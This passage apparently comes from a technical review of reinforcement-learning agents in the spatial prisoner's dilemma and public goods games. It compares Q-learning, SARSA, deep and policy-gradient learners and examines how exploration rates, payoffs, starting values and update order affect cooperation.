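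Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, used this rule to explain how people play. In laboratory games on networks, people who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected pay little attention to their neighbours. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

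Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 agents on a 10 by 10 lattice for 25 rounds, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each agent's payoff was its average over four neighbours, and with probability 0.2 an agent took the opposite of the action it had selected. The agents showed the moody pattern when the aspiration was between 0 and 1 and β was not too small, although their neighbours' actions affected them only through their payoffs. The table shows one update for an agent with p = 0.5, A = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

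| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff: cooperate | New p after cooperating | Payoff: defect | New p after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

An agent that cooperated becomes more willing to cooperate again as the number of neighbours who cooperated rises. An agent that defected becomes less willing to cooperate as that number rises, because exploiting cooperators yields a high payoff. In the simulations, this decline after defection was mild or absent, probably because agents that have defected for several rounds already have a probability of cooperating close to zero.

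An agent with an aspiration between S and P behaves like a noisy grim-trigger player, since it is dissatisfied only when it cooperates and gets little in return. An aspiration between P and R corresponds to win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that sustains cooperation between pairs of Q-learners, but the human pattern disappeared in this range. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards grim trigger because a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates every other round against someone who always defects. An earlier learning model by Cimini and Sánchez linked the moody pattern to win-stay, lose-shift, but Ezaki and colleagues argue that the pattern is built into that model, because every outcome except universal defection implies it.

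The agents match the overall pattern of people's responses, which is weaker evidence than a fit to individual decisions. People also copy one another, and Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62 per cent of strategic choices. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) tests the explanation on people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and also concludes that reinforcement learning accounts for the behaviour.

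Moody conditional cooperation can occur even when the overall level of cooperation is quite low. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, that level fell for about the first 20 rounds and then stayed flat, with random mistakes alone keeping it at 20 per cent or higher. Moody conditional cooperation is also not evidence of spatial reciprocity, since the pattern was much the same on a random network with four neighbours per agent and in well-mixed groups of five. It also persisted when up to half the players always defected.

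In *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) simulated "local" players, whose stimulus depends only on their own performance, and "global" players, whose stimulus comes from the whole neighbourhood. Both showed moody behaviour, but only global players sustained cooperation. Jia and colleagues attribute this to stronger conditional cooperation around the global players and to firmer borders around cooperative clusters.

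A stimulus from the whole neighbourhood presumably includes what the neighbours earn. If so, global players are not independent learners, and the finding belongs with the evidence on socially shaped rewards. With the payoffs in the table above, an agent that defects among cooperators raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the payoff of each of its four neighbours from 3 to 2.25. The average for all five falls from 3 to 2.8, so a player that responds to this average does not gain from defecting.

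### SARSA

SARSA differs from Q-learning in one term. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes there:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

SARSA updates its estimate using the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is exploratory, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best action. The two updates therefore differ only when the agent next takes the action it values less, which happens in 1 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.02. If the two actions differ in value by 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the update targets differ by only 0.0045 on average. The two algorithms should therefore behave almost identically at low exploration rates.

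In *The State-Action-Reward-State-Action Algorithm in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared SARSA learners with Fermi imitators on a 200 by 200 lattice, with α = 0.3, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.02. They give the equations for both SARSA and Q-learning and argue that SARSA suits games better because Q-learning tends to overestimate rewards. However, they ran no Q-learners, so they did not test whether the results hold across learning algorithms.

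In their first experiment, agents used SARSA only to choose which neighbour to consider copying, then used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 to decide whether to copy it. With T = 1.02 and S = 0, a central cluster of cooperators grew until it had eliminated the defectors. Cooperators also survived at higher temptations than they did among ordinary imitators. Clusters helped these agents, as they helped Mangold and colleagues' agents that learned when to copy. Both kinds of agent still responded to their neighbours' payoffs.

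Yang, Jiang and colleagues then let some agents learn to choose directly between cooperating and defecting. Each learner's state was the share of cooperators among itself and its neighbours. Cooperation was lowest when there were no such learners, highest when they made up 70 to 80 per cent of the population, and somewhat lower when everyone was a learner. They suggest that imitators beside learners tend to become cooperators, while learners surrounded by cooperators start to exploit them.

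Averaging two independent groups could not produce that peak, because the average would always lie between the levels in the two unmixed populations. Mixing must therefore have changed how at least one type behaved. It is less clear what the learners were mixed with, because the paper first describes the other agents as plain Fermi imitators and later as agents that use SARSA to choose whom to copy.

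*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) provides the only direct comparison of Q-learning and SARSA, but for a pair of agents in a more complicated game. The agents move between two situations with different payoffs, and their actions affect how often they move. Q-learners and SARSA learners both settled on a mixture of cooperation and defection, and agents with a low discount factor learned to defect permanently. This is some evidence that the results hold across algorithms, but it is limited because the payoffs in each situation do not form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and the analysis leaves out learning noise.

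### Deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. Updating the network after one state also changes its estimates for similar states, so agents can handle far more information than a table could hold. Many versions store past experiences in a replay pool and train on random samples from it, called minibatches. When the other agents are learning too, the pool may contain experiences with neighbours that have since changed their behaviour.

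When only two agents play, replacing the Q-table with a neural network seems to make little difference to which strategy they learn. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies an agent that learns by playing itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.6, the agent switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, whether it used a table or a small neural network. With the table, lower learning and exploration rates made cooperation more likely, as in the other studies of pairs.

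In *A reinforcement learning-based strategy updating model for the cooperative evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave agents on a lattice two matching convolutional networks, a type designed for grid-like data. The agents predicted their surroundings and their neighbours' behaviour, estimated future payoffs and then chose an action. Raising the discount factor enlarged the clusters of cooperators, while the temptation to defect had little effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the end point as "dynamic stability", which is more cautious than Zheng and colleagues' description of full cooperation.

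This result supports the claim that patience helps cooperation on a lattice, and it comes from a learner very different from the neighbour-counting table. But agents that predict their neighbours' behaviour are not quite independent learners, and prediction could contribute as much as patience does. Small minibatches also favoured cooperation when the replay pool was small, while larger ones favoured it as the pool grew. Because small minibatches make learning noisier, the result with small pools is consistent with learning noise helping cooperation, but the result with large pools suggests the opposite.

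*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) reports the most systematic test of network topology. Each of 32 agents had its own small neural network and met randomly chosen neighbours one at a time, so it could treat different neighbours differently, unlike a lattice agent. It saw only its current opponent's last action. After rescaling, the payoffs are those of the strict game with b = 0.25. The agents had γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 and played for 100,000 rounds. Son and colleagues generated 100 graphs of each of three types and measured the share of games in the last 100 rounds that ended in mutual defection.

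| Type of graph | What varied | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Random (Erdős–Rényi) | Chance of a link between any two agents, 0.1 to 1 | Complete in most runs once the chance exceeded 0.2, or about six neighbours each |
| Rewired ring (Watts–Strogatz) | Share of links moved at random, with the average number of neighbours fixed at four | Below 0.6 when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, above 0.9 when it was shorter than 3 |
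| Graph with hubs (Barabási–Albert) | Links each new agent brings, 1 to 4 | At most 0.6 when the average path was longer than 3, often above 0.8 when it was shorter than 2.5 |

Defection was more common on dense graphs and on graphs with a short average path, which is the number of links separating two agents, averaged over all pairs. The share of games ending in mutual defection does not give an exact level of cooperation, because some games pair a cooperator with a defector. A share of 0.6 means that 20 to 40 per cent of actions were cooperative, and a share of 0.9 means 5 to 10 per cent. Cooperation was therefore not always high, even on sparse graphs with long paths.

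Son and colleagues argue that having many neighbours has much the same effect as a low discount factor, because an agent seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row. The payoffs suggest a somewhat different explanation. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.5 in the next game if the next opponent is a retaliator, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. At γ = 0.99, cooperating is worthwhile if slightly more than one in five of the next opponents are retaliators. This condition does not depend on the number of neighbours. Density may matter because on a sparse graph a few neighbouring retaliators can make up most of one another's opponents, whereas on a dense graph each agent faces a mix close to the population average.

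The rewired rings come closest to isolating the effect of path length, because rewiring keeps the average number of neighbours the same. Son and colleagues propose that defection spreads faster when paths are short. But rewiring also breaks up triangles, where two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other, and losing them could weaken groups of retaliators. A large square lattice has long paths and no triangles, so testing the same agents on one would help separate the two explanations.

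Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners, but only on fully connected graphs, where any agent could choose any other. They varied how many of an opponent's past actions an agent saw (1, 5 or 10) and whether it also saw the opponent's identity, and ran each setting 20 times for 200,000 rounds. Without identities, the length of the history did not significantly affect final mutual cooperation. When agents saw identities, mutual cooperation fell below 0.3 with a history of one action but exceeded 0.5 with the longer histories, where its confidence intervals overlapped those of the runs without identities.

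Revealing identities seems to help defectors because it leaves them with less to learn than cooperators. Few agents choose a known defector, so a defector mostly plays the partner it has picked and only has to learn how to exploit that one agent. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which of them to punish. A longer history lets the cooperator recognise defectors by their behaviour and apply what it learned from one to the others.

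When agents did not see identities, cooperation took longer to reach its peak with longer histories, about 100,000 rounds compared with 50,000 for a history of one action, because defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid retaliators. In contrast, a longer memory raised cooperation among Ren and Zeng's partner-choosing agents on a lattice, although those agents also learned from a modified reward.

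### Policy-gradient methods

Like Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, a policy-gradient agent directly adjusts its probability of taking each action. But it learns from sampled rewards, making actions that did better than expected more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common version, limits how much these probabilities can change in one update.

The lattice studies here use a public goods game, so they provide only indirect evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups and either contributes 1 to all of them or contributes nothing. Each group multiplies its contributions by r and divides the result equally among its five members. An agent that contributes therefore gives 5 in total and gets r back from its own contributions. Whatever the others do, contributing lowers its immediate payoff when r is below 5 and raises it when r is above 5, so there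 is a dilemma only below 5.

In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a 200 by 200 lattice with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a central network evaluates the whole lattice during training. With the ordinary payoffs, all 50 runs ended in complete defection when r was below 5 and complete cooperation when it was above 5. At r = 5, cooperation averaged 42.5 per cent. The agents had a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and could observe their own last action and the number of cooperators around them, so neither impatience nor lack of information explains why they defected. However, training lasted only 1,000 iterations, and all the agents shared one policy.

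Yang, Xiang and colleagues then added a bonus equal to three-quarters of the number of cooperators in an agent's group, counting the agent itself. Cooperation took over at r = 4.4, close to what the reward formula predicts. Contributing immediately adds 0.75 to an agent's own bonus, which outweighs its loss of 5 − r once r exceeds 4.25. With or without the bonus, these agents cooperated only where cooperating brought a higher immediate reward.

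The one exception involved MAPPO's small reward for keeping a policy's choices random. Increasing this reward produced some cooperation below r = 5, but random choice alone would have that effect.

In Yang, Li and colleagues' *GRPO-GCC* (2025), agents learn through a policy-gradient algorithm that compares the rewards of several sampled actions with their average. Cooperators have their payoff multiplied by 1 + ρg(1 − g), where g is the share of cooperators on the lattice and ρ sets the strength of the bonus. The multiplier is largest when half the population cooperates. The paper reports more cooperation with this method than with Q-learning, Fermi imitation or the same algorithm without the bonus. Because the method includes the bonus, the comparison with Q-learning does not show that the policy-gradient algorithm itself favours cooperation.

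*PPO-ACT* (2025) keeps the reward equal to the game payoff and changes the training instead. Agents first learn a cooperative policy at one value of r, then continue training at another. This is a better test of ordinary payoffs, but it tests whether cooperation can survive the change in r, whereas most of the Q-learning studies test whether cooperation can emerge without pretraining.

### How many neighbours an agent has

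The effect of neighbourhood size can be compared across more algorithms than any other effect. Ku and colleagues found that cooperation peaked at three neighbours in their main settings, and that a best neighbourhood size existed throughout the range of learning rates and discount factors they examined, even where overall cooperation was low.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal Model for Multiagent Q-Learning Dynamics on Regular Graphs*, offer a theory for graphs on which every agent has the same number of neighbours. Their Q-learners have no state and no discount factor, so each agent has just two Q-values, which track its recent payoffs from cooperating and defecting. The agents choose by the Boltzmann rule, under which the better-rated action is more likely but not certain:

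probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp[β × (Q(D) − Q(C))])

Chu and colleagues derive equations for how the distribution of Q-values changes over time, treating each agent's neighbours as random draws from the population. The predictions closely matched simulations of 100 agents playing the weak game on lattices and random graphs, with 2 to 99 neighbours each. Cooperation fell as the temptation b or the number of neighbours rose, but the number of neighbours hardly mattered when b was close to 1.

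The theory succeeds while ignoring who is next to whom, so these agents need neither clusters nor reciprocity to cooperate. Much of their cooperation comes from random choice. Chu and colleagues set β to 2, so an agent that rates defection 0.5 higher than cooperation still cooperates 27 per cent of the time. With very many neighbours, their rule implies a cooperation level of 0.50 at b = 1, 0.40 at b = 1.5 and 0.34 at b = 2.

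Learning noise probably explains why smaller neighbourhoods favour cooperation. At b = 1.5, if 40 per cent of agents cooperate, defecting earns on average 0.2 more per game than cooperating. The payoff from defecting has a round-to-round standard deviation of 0.52 for an agent with two neighbours and 0.26 for one with eight, so an agent with fewer neighbours has more trouble detecting this advantage. At b = 1 the two actions earn the same, so there is no advantage for noise to obscure.

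| Study | Learning rule | Effect of more neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | Q-learning, γ mostly 0.9 | Cooperation rises up to three neighbours, then falls |
| Chu and colleagues | Q-learning on current payoffs only | Cooperation falls, but hardly at all when b is near 1 |
| Son and colleagues | Deep Q-learning, one opponent at a time | More mutual defection |
| Ezaki and Masuda | Bush–Mosteller | Less benefit from keeping the same neighbours |

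In these results, large neighbourhoods tend to be bad for cooperation, but probably for different reasons. Ku and colleagues' agents need a high discount factor, while Chu and colleagues' agents don't use one. Only Ku and colleagues found that cooperation rises from one neighbour to three. Among graphs with hubs, Son and colleagues found the least defection when each new agent brought a single link, which gives an average of about two neighbours.

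The general decline also has exceptions. *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Amaral, Wardil and Perc, 2016) studied agents that aspire to earn as much as their average neighbour. The number of neighbours and the shape of the network made little difference, and the agents formed small chessboard patterns instead of clusters. The 2023 study of agents that choose between intuition and deliberation found that more connections helped.

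### Findings that recur and findings that stand alone

The best-supported result across algorithms is that pairs of agents can learn win-stay, lose-shift. Separate groups have found this with table-based Q-learning, with Barfuss and Meylahn's Expected SARSA and with a neural network, but none of this evidence comes from a lattice. A high discount factor also helps both table-based and deep Q-learners cooperate on a lattice, though the policy-gradient results suggest that it is not enough by itself.

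Learners mixed with another type of agent can cooperate more than either type does alone. This happened on a lattice when Q-learners were mixed with tit-for-tat players and when SARSA learners were mixed with imitators. The SARSA result comes from only one paper. The effect also depends on the partner, since some players with fixed cooperation thresholds made Q-learners cooperate less.

Among Bush–Mosteller learners, both Ezaki and colleagues and Cimini and Sánchez found that network structure made little difference, though Ezaki and Masuda found an exception when benefits were large and neighbours were few. The evidence that Lévy noise has a greater effect than Gaussian noise comes only from self-regarding Q-learners, and the evidence that revealing identities is harmful comes only from deep Q-learners that choose partners in a fully connected population.

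Several of these lines of evidence also each depend heavily on one group. Much of the work on Q-learners that observe their neighbours comes from a single group of co-authors. Ou co-wrote the neighbourhood-size study and the review by Zheng and colleagues, and Zheng co-wrote two of the studies of pairs. Zhen Wang of Northwestern Polytechnical University is an author of both the regular-graph theory and the study of local and global players. The same university lists *Reinforcement learning facilitates an optimal interaction intensity for cooperation*, which finds that Bush–Mosteller learners cooperate most when the strength of their ties changes at a moderate rate. Zhaoqilin Yang is the first author of both *MAPPO-LCR* and *GRPO-GCC*.

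When papers share authors, a coding choice or default setting can pass from one paper to the next without anyone testing it. Independent reruns would guard against this. Son and colleagues have published their code and the settings for every experiment, so another group could check their results and run the same agents on a square lattice.

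## Whether the results hold across exploration rates, payoffs and run lengths

Lattice studies differ in much more than the mechanism they test. The two tables below give the settings of six studies. Mangold and colleagues appear twice because they changed the exploration rate and the run length when they let agents copy their neighbours. A dash means the paper's description of its model gives no figure.

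| Study | Payoffs | Temptation b | State | α | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangold and colleagues, plain learners | Weak | 1 to 2 | Own last action | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Mangold and colleagues, copying | Weak | 1.4 | Own role | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues | Weak | Mostly 1.6 | Own last action | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 (baseline) |
| Du and colleagues | Weak | Mostly 1.02 or 1.05 | Own last action | Mostly 0.1 | Mostly 0.95 | 0.01 |
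| Ku and colleagues | Strict | 0.1 | Cooperating neighbours | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Zhao and colleagues, threshold players | Strict | Mostly 0.1 | Cooperators among self and neighbours | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Zhao and colleagues, reputation | Strict | Varied | Cooperators among self and neighbours | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

| Study | Lattice | Updating | Steps per run | Runs per setting | Starting Q-values |
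|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mangold and colleagues, plain learners | 100 × 100 | One at a time | 20,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Mangold and colleagues, copying | 100 × 100 | One at a time | 100,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | 200 × 200 | One at a time | 100,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Du and colleagues | – | Simultaneous | 100,000 | – | 0 |
| Ku and colleagues | 50 × 50 | Simultaneous | 2,000,000 | 50 | Random, 0 to 1 |
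| Zhao and colleagues, threshold players | 100 × 100 | Simultaneous | At least 1,030,000 | – | Random, 0 to 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, reputation | 100 × 100 | Simultaneous | – | At least 20 | Random, 0 to 1 |

All three weak-game studies use a self-regarding state and start with Q-values of zero, while all three strict-game studies let agents see their neighbours and start with random Q-values. Any difference between the two groups' results could therefore have several causes besides the payoffs. The strict-game studies also share two co-authors, Li Chen and Jiqiang Zhang, and the same standard values of α, γ and ε, so their agreement with one another reveals little about other exploration rates.

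### What a fixed exploration rate does

An agent with a fixed exploration rate ε still sometimes acts at random, however much it has learned. *Oscillatory evolution of collective behavior in evolutionary games played with reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a well-mixed population of 10,000 self-regarding Q-learners. In each round, one randomly chosen agent played all the others and updated its Q-table. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell to ε/2 and stayed there, so the final level depended only on the exploration rate.

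If a fraction p of agents prefer cooperation in their current state, the measured cooperation level is p(1 − ε) + ε/2. A measured level of 10 per cent means that 9.6 per cent of agents prefer to cooperate if ε is 0.01, but only 2.9 per cent if ε is 0.15. Mangold's copying agents, which have the highest exploration rate in the table, explore by choosing randomly between copying and moving, so the formula does not apply to them.

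Exploration also makes neighbours less predictable. The chance that none of an agent's four neighbours explores in a given round is (1 − ε)⁴, but each neighbour departs from its preferred action only half as often as it explores.

| ε | Minimum cooperation level | No neighbour explores | At least one neighbour takes its less favoured action | Average rounds between an agent's own trials of that action |
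|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 96% | 2% | 200 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 92% | 4% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 81% | 10% | 40 |
| 0.15 | 7.5% | 52% | 27% | 13 |

The damage this does depends on how strict the agents are. Suppose an agent's four neighbours all prefer to cooperate and defect only when they explore. At ε = 0.15, an agent that cooperates only if all four cooperated last round would retaliate by mistake in 27 per cent of rounds. An agent that tolerates one defector would do so in only 3 per cent.

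Exploration lets agents return to an action they have given up. On a 100 by 100 lattice of defectors with ε = 0.01, some pair of neighbours will both try cooperation in the same round about once every two rounds. On a 50 by 50 lattice, this happens about once every eight rounds. If cooperation spreads from rare small clusters, a larger lattice gives it more chances to start.

### Who has varied the exploration rate

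Only one of these six studies, by Li and colleagues, reports a sweep of the exploration rate ε. Cooperation fell sharply at intermediate rates, and the fall began at a higher rate when the study's reputation rule penalised well-regarded defectors more heavily. But reputation affected both the reward and each agent's exploration rate, so the sweep does not show how a uniform ε affects agents that learn only from their payoffs.

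Ku and colleagues varied α and γ but kept ε at 0.01. So did Zhao and colleagues in their reputation study, except in one analysis of Q-values at ε = 0.05, which they did not compare with the same analysis at 0.01. Mangold and colleagues used two exploration rates, but for agents with different actions. The main results on threshold players and those of Du and colleagues are all at ε = 0.01.

Evidence from other settings suggests that the exploration rate matters. In their review, Zheng and colleagues cite a public goods study on spatial hypergraphs in which far-sighted agents were more likely to reciprocate when they explored little. They also cite a prisoner's dilemma study in which moderate "greediness" gave the most cooperation on several kinds of network, though they do not explain whether greedier agents explore less.

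For pairs of agents, Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the boundary between cooperation and defection depends on the discount factor, with a correction for the exploration rate. His simulations covered rates from 0.01 to 0.1. *Learned Collusion* (2023) reports that frequent experimentation helps pairs leave mutual defection but makes cooperation harder to sustain. Spells of cooperation give way to disorganised phases in which neither agent clearly prefers either action. These phases last long enough to lower the Q-values, and the pair falls back into defection.

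A lattice could have the same trade-off, with a best exploration rate that depends on how many neighbours can make mistakes. The standard value of 0.01 may or may not be close to that rate.

### How the weak game can flatter cooperation

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, both actions earn zero against defectors, so an agent can learn that defection earns more only from rounds in which a neighbour cooperates. If all four neighbours prefer defection and explore at ε = 0.02, they all defect in 96 per cent of rounds.

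On average, an agent that cooperates among such neighbours gets 0.01 × (b − 1) less per game than if it defected. This loss is 0.004 at b = 1.4 and would be only 0.01 at b = 2. In the strict game with b = 0.1, the loss is always 0.1. Once defection is widespread, the loss from cooperating in even the harshest weak game is therefore a tenth of that in a mild strict game.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a self-regarding Q-learning agent that has fixed rewards and has settled on defection. Its Q-value for defecting again exceeds its Q-value for switching to cooperation by exactly the difference between the two rewards, whatever the values of α and γ. As that difference shrinks, smaller disturbances can reverse the agent's preference.

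Agents in the weak game can also keep returning to cooperation. As in Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles, an agent among defectors returns to cooperation once its estimate for defecting drops below its outdated estimate for cooperating. In the strict game it then loses b against every defector and soon has a reason to stop, whereas in the weak game it earns zero again and its estimate for cooperating falls only gradually.

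Starting values of zero strengthen the effect. If all the entries and rewards are zero, every update leaves the entries at zero, and the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. A program that chooses at random would produce 50 per cent cooperation, as with Mangold's isolated agents. One that takes the first of two equal entries would produce almost complete cooperation or defection, depending on which action comes first. Random starting values rule out such ties at the start.

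The simulations are consistent with this account but do not test it in isolation. Mangold's plain learners kept cooperating at every temptation up to 2, though at very low levels on a full lattice. When Du and colleagues gave reputation no weight, cooperators remained scattered across the grid after 100,000 steps. By contrast, Ku's learners, playing the strict game with one neighbour, defected almost always at b = 0.1, and Zhao and colleagues found complete defection above b = 0.18, which corresponds to a temptation payoff of only 1.18.

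Ku's one-neighbour agents also differ from Mangold's in what they observe, how fast they learn, when they update and where their Q-values start. Ku and colleagues attribute the agents' remaining cooperation entirely to exploration, but the agents switched action in about 2 per cent of rounds, twice as often as random choice at ε = 0.01 would cause. Either a little of the cooperation had another cause, or exploring agents always took the less favoured action, which would raise the minimum cooperation rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent.

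The comparison reverses with more neighbours. Strict-game learners that count cooperators among themselves and four neighbours reached a cooperation level of 0.47 at b = 0.1, well above the self-regarding learners on a full lattice in the weak game. The weak payoffs make defection harder to learn, but what an agent observes can matter more. Rerunning Mangold's plain learners with S lowered from 0 to −0.1 would isolate the effect of the payoffs.

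### When a steady state is a slow transient

Ku's runs are 100 times as long as Mangold's shortest ones, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how much agents have learned. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, each repeat of a settled agent's preferred action removes 15 per cent of the remaining error in its Q-value for Mangold's learners and 1 per cent for Ku's. (A sentence in the paper describes a high α as slowing learning down, but the formulas imply the opposite.)

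An agent takes far longer to correct its estimates for the actions it favours less. If it prefers defection in both states, it switches to cooperation with probability ε/2 per round and cooperates twice in a row with probability of roughly (ε/2)². The next table gives the estimated time, based on these probabilities, for the agent to replace 99 per cent of an outdated estimate.

| Study | Estimate for switching to cooperation | Estimate for continuing to cooperate | Length of run |
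|---|---|---|---|
| Mangold and colleagues, plain learners | 330 steps | 33,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Li and colleagues, baseline rate | 290 steps | 29,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| Du and colleagues, α = 0.1 | 8,700 steps | 1.7 million steps | 100,000 steps |

In two of the three studies, an agent that has settled on defection would end the run with an outdated estimate of the value of continued cooperation. As with bad payoff shocks, the errors that last are mostly underestimates of that value, so some low cooperation levels may still be rising when the run ends.

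Zhao and colleagues' reputation study gives direct evidence that cooperation can take a long time to settle. Cooperation stayed near 0.5 for about the first 10,000 steps. At temptations close to the point where cooperation fails, it then collapsed almost completely and recovered only after about 100,000 steps. In some cases, a run as long as those of Li or Du would have ended in or near the collapse, and defection would have appeared to win. At b = 0.47, clusters of cooperators were still growing between 70 million and 150 million steps. These agents learn from a reward that includes their neighbours' payoffs, so ordinary learners may not change as slowly. Even so, a flat curve over the last few thousand steps is weak evidence of a steady state.

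Averages can also hide changes within a run, such as Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles, and differences between runs. Zhao's runs near b = 0.47 ended either in complete defection or at about 80 per cent cooperation. If the runs were split evenly between these outcomes, average cooperation would be about 40 per cent, even though no run settled at that level.

### Sudden bursts of cooperation

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Cooperation stayed near its equilibrium for a long time, jumped suddenly and then sank back, and this cycle repeated. It begins because both actions earn the same reward at equilibrium, so the gaps between Q-values shrink until small changes in reward can switch an agent's choice. A small increase in cooperation then raises the reward for both actions. Agents exploring cooperation get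 a higher reward than the Q-value they had learned for it, so they keep cooperating, which raises the rewards further. Eventually they learn that defection now earns more, and cooperation falls again.

Each learning parameter changed the cycle:

| Change | Time between bursts | Size of bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher α | Shorter | Smaller |
| Higher γ | Longer | Larger |
| Higher ε | Shorter | Larger |

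With γ = 0, random fluctuations hid the cycle. It did not occur in the prisoner's dilemma.

The weak prisoner's dilemma lies on the border between these two games because S equals P. The gaps between defectors' Q-values can shrink much as they do in the snowdrift game, so similar bursts might occur on a weak-game lattice. The intervals between bursts would be longest for slow, patient learners. Du and colleagues average over the last 5,000 steps, which could fall between two bursts or coincide with one. Plotting cooperation over the whole run would be an easy way to find out whether the bursts occur.

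### Starting values

In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, the starting Q-values do not affect where Zhang and colleagues' agents end up. They do in the stag hunt, a game in which the best reply is to do what the other player does. With starting Q-values that held agents to their initial preferences, the dividing line was 55.5 per cent cooperators, so a population with 56 per cent moved to cooperation and one with 55 per cent moved to defection.

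Rewards that include the neighbours' payoffs can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of this kind. This helps explain why the outcome of Zhao's reputation study depended on the random start near the transition. Zhao and colleagues' approximate theory also predicts a range of temptations at which either cooperation or defection can last, depending on the population's history. By contrast, Li and colleagues varied the initial share of cooperators and the initial reputations and found no effect on the final level of cooperation, but they started every Q-value at zero.

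Random starting values can also look like learning. In the runs that ended in defection, Zhao's agents rarely had three or more cooperating neighbours, so their preferences in those states stayed nearly random. About half of them preferred cooperation there only because of their starting values. Since agents prefer defection in the states they visit often, a plot of preferences would show cooperation becoming more common as the number of cooperating neighbours rises, even if no agent had learned to reciprocate.

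This casts some doubt on Ku's evidence for conditional cooperation in the largest neighbourhoods, where agents almost never see most of their neighbours cooperate. It matters less with three or four neighbours, because agents visit even the rarest states thousands of times in two million rounds. Counting only the states that an agent has visited often enough to overwrite its starting values would remove the problem.

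The effect of starting Q-values also depends on how a study calculates rewards. Using the sum of four payoffs instead of their average multiplies every reward by four, which has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing its starting Q-values by four. Two studies that both use starting Q-values between 0 and 1 can therefore give their agents very different initial expectations relative to the rewards.

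### The order of moves

Huberman and Glance showed that update order can determine whether imitators cooperate, but none of the six studies compares simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating for learners. Under simultaneous updating, a mistaken defection lasts one round and every neighbour can respond to it. When agents act one at a time, the defection stands until the agent that made it acts again. Any given neighbour has an even chance of acting before then, and may act several times.

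This difference is serious for win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that sustains cooperation in pairs. Suppose two players use it but take turns, each responding to the other's latest action. If one defects by mistake while the other cooperates, the defector does well and keeps defecting, and the cooperator switches to defection on its turn. The next player to act switches back to cooperation, and the other then exploits it. Without another mistake, the pair never returns to mutual cooperation, and each player cooperates only about a third of the time. The recovery seen in pairs depends on both players switching in the same round, so it should not carry over directly to lattices that update one agent at a time.

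### Which comparisons are fair

Comparisons within a paper are fair when only one setting changes, as when Ku compares neighbourhood sizes, Du compares reputation weights, and Li compares exploration rules with reputation removed from the reward. Mangold's copying agents with the "persist" action can be compared fairly with those without it, but neither group can be compared fairly with the plain learners, because the exploration rate and run length also changed.

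A few comparisons between papers are also reasonable. Mangold's plain learners on a full lattice and Li's agents without influence from reputation play the same game with nearly the same learning parameters, so their cooperation levels should agree at the same b. Ku's four-neighbour agents and Zhao's population without threshold players have the same payoffs, learning parameters and update order. They differ mainly in whether the state includes the agent's own action, so comparing them is a fair but rough test of how that information affects cooperation.

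Weak-game and strict-game results can't be fairly ranked by their temptation payoff, because the penalty for cooperating among defectors is so different. Mangold's results also don't show that Q-learners resist temptation better than Fermi imitators do, because only the learners can bring back an action that has disappeared. A fair test would have the imitators also act at random with probability ε.

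Small differences in cooperation between studies with different exploration rates mean little until the cooperation rates are converted into the share of agents that prefer cooperation. Results after 20,000 steps and after two million are comparable only if both populations have stopped changing. Checking this requires the full time series and runs from more than one starting point.
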